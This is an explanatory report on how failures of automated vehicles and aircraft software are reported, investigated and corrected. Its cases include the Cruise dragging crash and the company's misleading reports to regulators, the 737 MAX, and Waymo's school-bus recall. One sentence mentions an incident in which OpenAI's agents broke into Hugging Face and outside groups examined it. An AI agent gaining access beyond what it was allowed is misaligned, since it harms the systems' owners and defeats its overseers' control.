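It also matters who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers kill 800 people in vehicles and 200 pedestrians. If driverless cars killed 640 people in vehicles and 260 pedestrians instead, total deaths would fall by 10 per cent, but deaths among pedestrians, who never agreed to take part, would rise by 30 per cent. A separate limit on pedestrian deaths would prevent this, as would a rule that no group may become worse off.

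Kalra and Groves's case also depends on what companies do with the experience they gain, because improvement isn't automatic. Airliners became safer in an industry that has strict reporting of accidents and critical events and acts on the reports. Their pilots could also correct many of the new systems' mistakes. A car company may keep its data to itself, and an update that corrects one fault can introduce another. A death soon after the cars are introduced may also frighten the public and delay cars that would have saved lives.

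Junietz and colleagues propose limiting the number of automated cars sold at first. They would initially accept about 23 additional fatal accidents a year on German motorways from these cars. Once automated cars have replaced conventional ones, they would have to be clearly safer than the cars they replaced.

The United States has a limit of this kind, though not for every company. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, accepted a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year in return for an exemption from some federal standards. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* ("The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, yet Tesla certified it itself") notes that the Cybercab has no such cap, because Tesla certified it as fully compliant. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it rewrites its standards, which could remove the cap for other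 companies too.

If 2,500 taxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 125 million miles, over which human drivers would kill between one and two people. Even if the taxis were 50 per cent more dangerous, they would cause less than one additional death a year on average. Deaths would be too rare to reveal the higher risk for many years, so the regulator would have to look for it in less serious crashes and near misses.

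## How are accidents and near misses reported and investigated?

A regulator can learn from minor crashes and near misses only if somebody reports them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

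The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The FAA started it in 1975 but soon asked NASA to run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts can call the people who report for details, and then remove anything that would identify them before publishing the report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it led to an accident.

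### Who has to report what

Other systems rely on legal duties or on volunteers.

| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | A hazard or mistake short of an accident | NASA, and the public without names | Errors that nobody noticed |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Companies that NHTSA names | A crash during or just after the use of automation | NHTSA, and the public with some fields withheld | Near misses and mileage |
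| US medical-device reports | Makers, importers and hospitals; others voluntarily | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction that may involve a device | FDA, and the public in edited form | Number of uses, and proof of cause |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or other serious harm linked to the system | National authorities | Near misses, and any duty to publish |
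| AI Incident Database | Volunteers | A published account of harm or near harm | Everyone | Whatever the press did not cover |

NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automation in 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes in which driver assistance or an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A company must report a crash within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person was hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.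 Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order also covers crashes in which the automated car contributed to someone else's collision without touching anything. It therefore covers the crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, which Waymo's own comparison leaves out. But the order does not require a report when a Waymo illegally passes a stopped school bus without causing a crash.

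In its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It already expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, at roughly two hours each. The workload is a fair concern, since a cautious car might brake for something several times an hour. A narrow trigger, such as emergency braking within two metres of a pedestrian, would produce far fewer reports. The car could detect most of these events by itself, but it would miss any in which it never detected the pedestrian.

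Outsiders don't see everything in the reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets companies ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. Outsiders need at least the version and the description to find out whether an update caused a series of crashes.

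Under US law, manufacturers of medical devices have 30 days to report most events, or five working days if they must act quickly to prevent serious harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. Reporting depends on somebody connecting the harm with the device. A doctor who overlooks a bleed because a program marked the scan as normal may never learn that the program was wrong.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is sensible for software that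 its maker can replace overnight. But Article 73 mostly excludes cars and aircraft. It covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect before the Act's rules for those systems begin to apply in December 2027.

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, needs no legal power to collect its material, because volunteers submit news articles and other published accounts. Editors group the accounts that describe the same event. The database is useful for finding similar cases in different industries, but its editors have no access to logs, so they usually can't determine whether a learned component failed.

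### Why counts do not give rates

NHTSA describes its order as an early-warning mechanism and does not ask for mileage. The number of reports a company files depends on three things:

expected reports = M × r × q,

where M is the number of miles its cars drive with automation on, r is their crash rate per mile and q is the share of crashes that the company hears about and reports.

Suppose company A's cars drive 500 million miles and crash once per million miles. The cars send the company data after a crash, so A learns of 90 per cent of its crashes and files 450 reports. Company B's cars drive 100 million miles and crash three times per million. Most of them can't send such data, so B learns of only 20 per cent of its crashes and files 60 reports. A files more than seven times as many reports, although its cars crash a third as often. Even after adjusting for mileage, B would look safer,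 with 0.6 reported crashes per million miles compared with 0.9 for A.

NHTSA warns that makers of driver-assistance systems may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. It also warns that comparing reports from different years is risky, because the 2025 amendment changed which crashes companies must report.

The reports are still useful. If several of them describe cars hitting parked fire engines, the regulator has good reason to investigate, however many miles the cars have driven.

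### An investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents and serious incidents, meaning events that very nearly became accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains the annex.

The investigation of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus that pitched down twice off Western Australia in 2008, shows how the process works. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau took charge because the aircraft was registered in Australia. Its investigators first secured the aircraft, the flight recorders and the air-data units so that nobody could repair or alter them. Under Annex 13, France, where Airbus designed the aircraft, and the United States, where the air-data units were made, could send representatives and technical advisers. This allows manufacturers to contribute their knowledge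 without controlling the inquiry.

The investigators then established the facts from the recorders, interviews and tests. They concluded that the air-data unit that sent the false readings had probably labelled one kind of measurement as another. But they could not reproduce the fault in extensive tests, and never determined what had triggered it.

Before publishing, the investigating country sends a draft to the other countries taking part, which normally have 60 days to comment. It should publish the final report within a year if it can. The Australian report took just over three years, with interim reports along the way. Investigators can recommend changes at any stage, even before they have a complete explanation. A country that receives a recommendation does not have to follow it, but under Annex 13 it has 90 days to reply with what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

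### Why investigators do not assign blame

Annex 13 states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A pilot who expects investigators to pass every word to a prosecutor has good reason to say little, even though later crews may need to know what that pilot misunderstood. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than investigation, but a country's authorities may release them if they judge that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. American law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

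Police and courts can still run their own inquiries, as they did after the Tempe crash, which largely answers the objection that an inquiry without blame lets the guilty escape. But a safety investigation is never fully separate from blame, because anyone can read the published report and draw conclusions about who was at fault.

Annex 13 also requires the investigating body to be independent of the aviation regulator, which may have approved the faulty design or failed to make a rule that would have prevented it. The NTSB was able to criticise NHTSA after the crash at Delray Beach because Congress had separated the NTSB in 1975 from the Department of Transportation, which NHTSA belongs to. However, an independent investigator usually has no power to order changes.

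### Two ways to explain one accident

Investigators also need to decide what counts as an explanation. Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a road worker in a grey rain cape at dusk. The learned detector gave him too low a score. A lidar monitor registered something, but engineers had made it less sensitive because rain kept causing needless stops. A remote supervisor could have stopped the shuttle but was watching eight vehicles, twice as many as a year before. The town had moved the roadworks that afternoon without telling the operator.

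The psychologist James Reason, who wrote *Human Error* (1990), saw safety as a series of defences, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, such as the supervisor who looked at the wrong screen. Others are *latent conditions*, which managers and designers may have created long before the accident. Here the defences are the detector, the monitor, the supervisor and the town's notice of roadworks. An investigator would find the hole in each defence and recommend closing it, for instance by adding pictures of capes to the training data and restoring the monitor's sensitivity.

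Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers, managers, regulators and software all have to keep the system within safe limits. Each acts on a model of the situation and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. An investigator using her method would ask why making the monitor less sensitive seemed reasonable at the time. Suppose the engineers, and the managers who gave each supervisor more vehicles, saw a daily count of needless stops and passenger complaints but no count of the objects the monitor had missed. Every reduction in sensitivity would have looked like an improvement. The operator would have to start measuring misses as well as restore the old setting, because otherwise the complaints would return and the engineers would probably lower the sensitivity again.

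Reason's model is easier to explain and quickly yields a list of repairs. A good investigator using it would also find the managers' decisions, which it classes as latent conditions. But because it pictures defences as separate slices, it can hide the fact that one cause, the pressure to reduce needless stops, weakened two of them at once. Leveson's model is better suited to shared causes like this, and to accidents in which no component failed, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. However, it takes more work, requires access to people and documents inside the company, and gives no obvious point at which to stop asking who shaped whose decisions.

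### Recording and replaying a learned component

An ordinary car's crash recorder stores things like speed and braking for a few seconds before an impact. This can show that the car did not brake, but not that its network took a man for a shadow. To investigate that, somebody has to have kept:

- the data from each sensor, with exact times and calibration settings;
- the version of the network, including its weights, and of the map and other software;
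- the network's output at each step, and what the rest of the system did with it;
- messages between the car and its remote staff.

Keeping all the sensor data is difficult. Nine cameras, each taking ten pictures a second with eight million pixels and three bytes per pixel, produce

9 × 10 × 8,000,000 × 3 ≈ 2.2 billion bytes a second,

or nearly 80 terabytes in a ten-hour day. Compression helps, but may alter the pictures slightly. Developers therefore often save only the period around a trigger, such as hard braking or an impact. If the car misses a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, nothing may trigger a recording. International rules ask for much less than investigators would want. UN Regulation 157 requires automated cars to record events such as switching the system on or a request for the driver to take over, but not camera pictures.

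To replay a failure, engineers load the same version of the network, feed it the recorded data and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. The outputs may differ even if the records are complete, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, or because the original computer may have skipped a picture when it was busy. A difference in the fourth decimal place matters if the system ignores any object with a score below 0.5 and the object in question scored 0.4999. Engineers also need a simulator to work out what would have happened if the car had braked, because the recorded pictures come from a car that didn't brake.

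Even a perfect replay reproduces the error without explaining it. Suppose the network gives a man in a dark coat a score of 0.2, and engineers lighten the coat in the recorded picture and get 0.7. They have learned that the coat mattered in this picture, but not whether the training data contained too few dark coats or mislabelled them, or whether the editing changed something else that the network responds to. To find out, they need the training data, and they may have to retrain the network with corrected data to test their answer. Programs meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some of these programs produced much the same highlights after the researchers had replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

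EASA separates the explanations a pilot needs during a flight from those developers and investigators need afterwards. Investigators have more time than pilots but need more detail, and the maker may be the only one with the tools to read the data.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions about the car's design.

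The taxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Speed of taxi (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 |
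| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake | 19.1 |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

After a collision, Cruise's software used its latest tracking data to determine which side of the car had been hit, and chose its response accordingly. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, although a camera on the left had her legs in view throughout the incident. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have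 done after a frontal collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software treated this as an unacceptable place to stop. The taxi might have driven up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because her body was making a wheel slip.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The parts had largely worked as Cruise intended, but in a situation Cruise had not designed them for, which is the kind of failure ISO 21448 covers. Exponent reported when the system lost track of the woman, but did not explain what in the system's learned components made her hard to follow.

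Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her is more contentious. Exponent estimated that a human driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan hit her. It also wrote that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been enough.

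Koopman points to earlier chances to respond. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way. The taxi had also sped up by 8 mph while she was in its lane, because a learned component predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Nobody disputes the failure after the impact, and Exponent itself concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the collision and not driven on without checking.

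### What Cruise told the regulators

Remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the taxi within seconds. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one of them saw the woman on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. But Cruise's incident team at first classed the crash as minor, and its managers spent the night trying to correct news stories that did not mention the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that left out the dragging.

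Cruise controlled the evidence almost from the start. The police let the company take the taxi that night instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. Koopman found no mention of a methodical plan to preserve evidence beyond downloading the car's data. Under Annex 13, an independent investigator would have secured the vehicle first.

A Cruise engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators later that day. Its representatives did not mention the dragging because they planned to show it by playing the full 45-second video. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. City police and fire officials did see it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but Cruise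 omitted the dragging from both the written report it had to file within one day and its ten-day report.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency. According to a statement by Cruise, the department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and finally described the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. The chief executive resigned, others involved in briefing regulators left, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. By January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

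Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed any regulators and could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Later events make this conclusion look generous. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis.

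NHTSA has since extended the one-day deadline to five days, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained. More time may lead to more complete first reports, but it would not have solved the problem at Cruise, where the people who approved the report's wording left out something their colleagues already knew, and left it out again more than a week later.

### Investigators for automated vehicles and for AI

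Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors to investigate automated-vehicle incidents in order to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They will have powers to enter premises, take evidence and demand information, so they would not depend on a company to choose which video to show them. The transport minister appoints them, as with Britain's existing investigators of air, rail and sea accidents, so their independence will depend partly on how the department behaves. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

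Others have proposed an investigation body for AI in general. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, that would review plans, monitor systems in use and investigate serious failures. In August 2026 the research groups METR and Redwood Research published outside examinations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

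A general investigative body could develop skills that every industry needs, such as replaying a network and examining its training data, and it would cover fields that have no independent investigator of their own. But most of what the NTSB learned from the Tempe crash concerned brakes, road design and the supervision of drivers, and a team that mainly understood networks might have missed it. For cars and aircraft, it seems better to give the existing investigators access to a shared laboratory for learned components. Under either arrangement, investigators would need a legal right to the maker's data, since outsiders who work by invitation see only what the company agrees to show them.

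## How do findings change the design, and do the fixes work?

Most accident investigators can only recommend changes, so somebody with more power has to act on their findings. In aviation, a regulator can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legal order that keeps an aircraft on the ground until its operator makes a stated change. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and fix it free of charge. This is a *recall*, even when the fix is a remote software update. Engineers redesign the faulty part, test it and install it, and then somebody has to check in service that the fault has gone. NHTSA can open a *recall query* if it doubts that a remedy worked.

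This process can stall at any step. In 2017, after the crash at Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for, and to find better ways of detecting inattentive drivers. Five replied, but Tesla still had not replied when the board met in February 2020 to discuss the death at Mountain View.

### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 on its way from Cancún to Newark pitched down at cruising height without a command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. (Neither this case nor that of the Boeing 737 MAX involved machine learning.)

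Airbus suspected a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, and concluded that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software. On 28 November it alerted airlines, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. The agency warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to correct each affected aircraft by the end of the next day, and before it carried passengers again.

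About 6,000 aircraft needed the correction. On most of them, mechanics reinstalled the previous software version, which took a few hours, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

The physical cause is uncertain. Clive Dyer, a space-weather researcher at the University of Surrey, pointed out that solar radiation was unremarkable on the day of the upset and thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was more likely. The airlines could act without knowing the cause. Going back to the older software was fairly safe because it had a long service record, although they gave up whatever the newer version had improved. Grounding thousands of aircraft after one upset in which nobody died was reasonable because the possible harm was so large and the correction so cheap.

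### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The one it was using read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again and again.

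The same aircraft had behaved the same way the day before. That crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out important details, including how they had regained control. The mechanics treated the problem as a minor instrument fault, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

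Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond. In December its engineers estimated that, without a design change, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the estimate and criticised the FAA's response in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

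The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the rate is

15 / (4,800 × 3,000 × 25) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour,

or about 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But only about 300 of the aircraft were flying that winter. Over four months they would fly some 300,000 hours, so the estimate implies only about a 1 in 80 chance of another crash in that time. This may explain why waiting seemed tolerable.

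On 10 March 2019, less than four and a half months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. This could have been very bad luck, but the estimate also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If only half had done so, the expected number of crashes over those four months would have been about 0.6. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor as instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand and bring the nose up.

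China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. In Boeing's new design, MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it. The long grounding also gave engineers time to find a hazard that had played no part in either crash. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator tested what would happen if a few bits in the flight-control computer changed at random, and found another way for the tail to move without a command. Boeing then had to make the aircraft's two computers check each other. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

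A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. The act also set a deadline for new airliner types to have a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022 Congress exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX from this requirement in exchange for other safety changes.

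### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software that changes how its cars predict what other road users will do |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
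| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to correct the fault without waiting for its next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | The corrected software reaches the whole fleet in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | More violations in Austin, Texas |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant tells a car that the bus's signals are not active |
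| 25 March | Another violation in Austin |
| November | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as being in the way and needing to move on. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, which began with the August release because the new predictions made the software classify cars as blocking a bus more often. Waymo did not say whether the change involved retraining a network. Either way, engineers who tested only the predictions might have seen an improvement, because the fault lay in how an older part of the software used them.

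Waymo noticed the first case through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. The agency's notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for opening the evaluation, and its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) refers to a single report of one incident. In late November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and would file a recall for it. By then Waymo had finished updating its cars. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, so in this case the recall recorded a correction Waymo had already made.

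The correction made Waymo's cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district disagreed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after Waymo told it in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that cannot explain the violations in December and January, which brought the total to 24.

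Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect it had described. Some of Austin's other cases may not have led to citations by then, but some probably had other causes, which a fix for this defect would not have addressed.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. If each car met a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, the rule for failure-free tests would exclude only failure rates above 3/240, or about 1 in 80. Waymo described the session as a way to collect data on different light patterns, and it was better suited to that purpose. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards.

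The incident of 12 January had a different cause. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. No update to the car's predictions could have prevented the assistant's mistake, but Waymo could design the car to require stronger evidence for driving on than for waiting. For instance, a second person could check the scene whenever the car's cameras detect a stop arm.

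The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. A guarantee was too much to ask of any software, and the pause would have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours a day. But a temporary pause would have protected children while Waymo found out whether the update worked.

Nobody has reported an injury from these violations, although in one case a student was crossing the street when the car moved off. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, said that his department had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, so Waymo's 24 were a small part of the problem. He added, however, that about 98 per cent of those cited in the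 first semester were not cited again. The comparison disadvantages Waymo because its many cars encounter far more buses than one driver does. It still shows that the usual penalty, a $300 fine, corrected most human drivers faster than Waymo corrected its fleet.

NHTSA closed its first evaluation in November 2026 and opened the recall query, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo completed its remedy. Most of the incidents in Austin's figures, which run up to January, occurred before the remedy, so NHTSA presumably knows of others, but it has not published a breakdown. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents after the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still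 running school bus stop signs*.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools in Austin are closed for much of the summer, so that period includes only roughly 20 weeks of term. In the two months after the November update, the district recorded a violation about every two weeks. At that rate, it would have recorded about ten more in 20 weeks, and the chance of recording none would be less than 1 in 10,000. If the cars met as many buses as before and the cameras on the buses still caught violations, the cars' behaviour has almost certainly improved. But 20 weeks without a citation cannot exclude a remaining rate of one violation every seven weeks.

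### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's checks on drivers might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after learning of crashes in cars that had received the update. By May it had identified 20. It also had concerns from its own tests, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily opt out again. Without mileage figures, the 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed. The optional settings were a clearer weakness, because the drivers most likely to misuse the system were probably the most likely to turn them off.

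More warnings do not necessarily make drivers more attentive. In an IIHS experiment published in 2024, 14 volunteers drove a Tesla for a month. They learned how quickly to respond to keep the warnings from escalating, so the strongest warnings became rarer even though the drivers were still doing other things. A company that judged its remedy by the number of these warnings would have concluded that it was working.

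### Correcting a network

Boeing's engineers could write the correction to MCAS as a few rules, and reviewers could read them. Developers have to retrain a neural network instead, which can change its answers to unrelated pictures. Researchers use the term *negative flip* for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The total changes by

new errors = old errors − corrected errors + negative flips.

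Suppose a detector misses 500 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a test set, and a retrained version misses 400. The developers may have corrected 100 misses and introduced none, or corrected 350 and introduced 250, perhaps all of them involving people in wheelchairs. The retrained version would score 99.6 per cent in either case.

Researchers have long known that training a neural network on something new can make it forget what it learned before. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. It soon lost almost everything it had learned about adding one. Developers can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by keeping the old examples in the training data. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues compared old and new language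 models on a standard set of tasks. Throughout, they found negative flips, which are examples that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues reduced the number of flips in image classifiers, but did not eliminate them, by giving extra weight to examples that the old version had classified correctly.

Retraining a network can change its behaviour even when the data stay the same. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied about ten times as much on some kinds of degraded pictures, such as pixelated ones. Retraining a detector to correct one fault may therefore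 also change how well it works in conditions that the ordinary test set does not cover.

An update can also make people worse at supervising a system. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied programs that predicted reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. Training on more data made the programs more accurate but introduced errors in cases that earlier versions had got right. In a separate experiment, people who had learned when to trust a program sometimes did worse after it became more accurate, because it now made mistakes in cases they had stopped checking.

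None of these experiments involved a vehicle, and companies rarely publish the negative flips in their safety-critical networks. The experiments show that regressions are common after retraining, but not how often they are dangerous. Developers who replay earlier situations to test a new version should therefore examine every new error, even when the overall score is good.

A correction may also cover the reported case but miss others like it. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had taken measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. They had either failed to recognise the construction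 zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its cars now recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down if they might be in one.

A broader correction is to constrain the learned component with a written rule, such as "never pass an extended stop arm". The rule applies whatever would otherwise lead the car to proceed, including a remote assistant's answer. But the car still has to detect the stop arm, and the rule needs exceptions, for example when a police officer waves traffic past a broken-down bus. An even simpler correction is to limit where and when the cars drive. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, Waymo used operational changes as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA.

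### The speed of updates

Waymo began installing its school-bus correction six days after deciding on it, and finished 12 days later. Boeing's correction took about two years from the first crash. Fast remote updates shorten the time in which a known fault can hurt someone, but they also leave less time to find out what else has changed. The August release that led to the school-bus violations was an update, and Waymo had it running widely within about four weeks.

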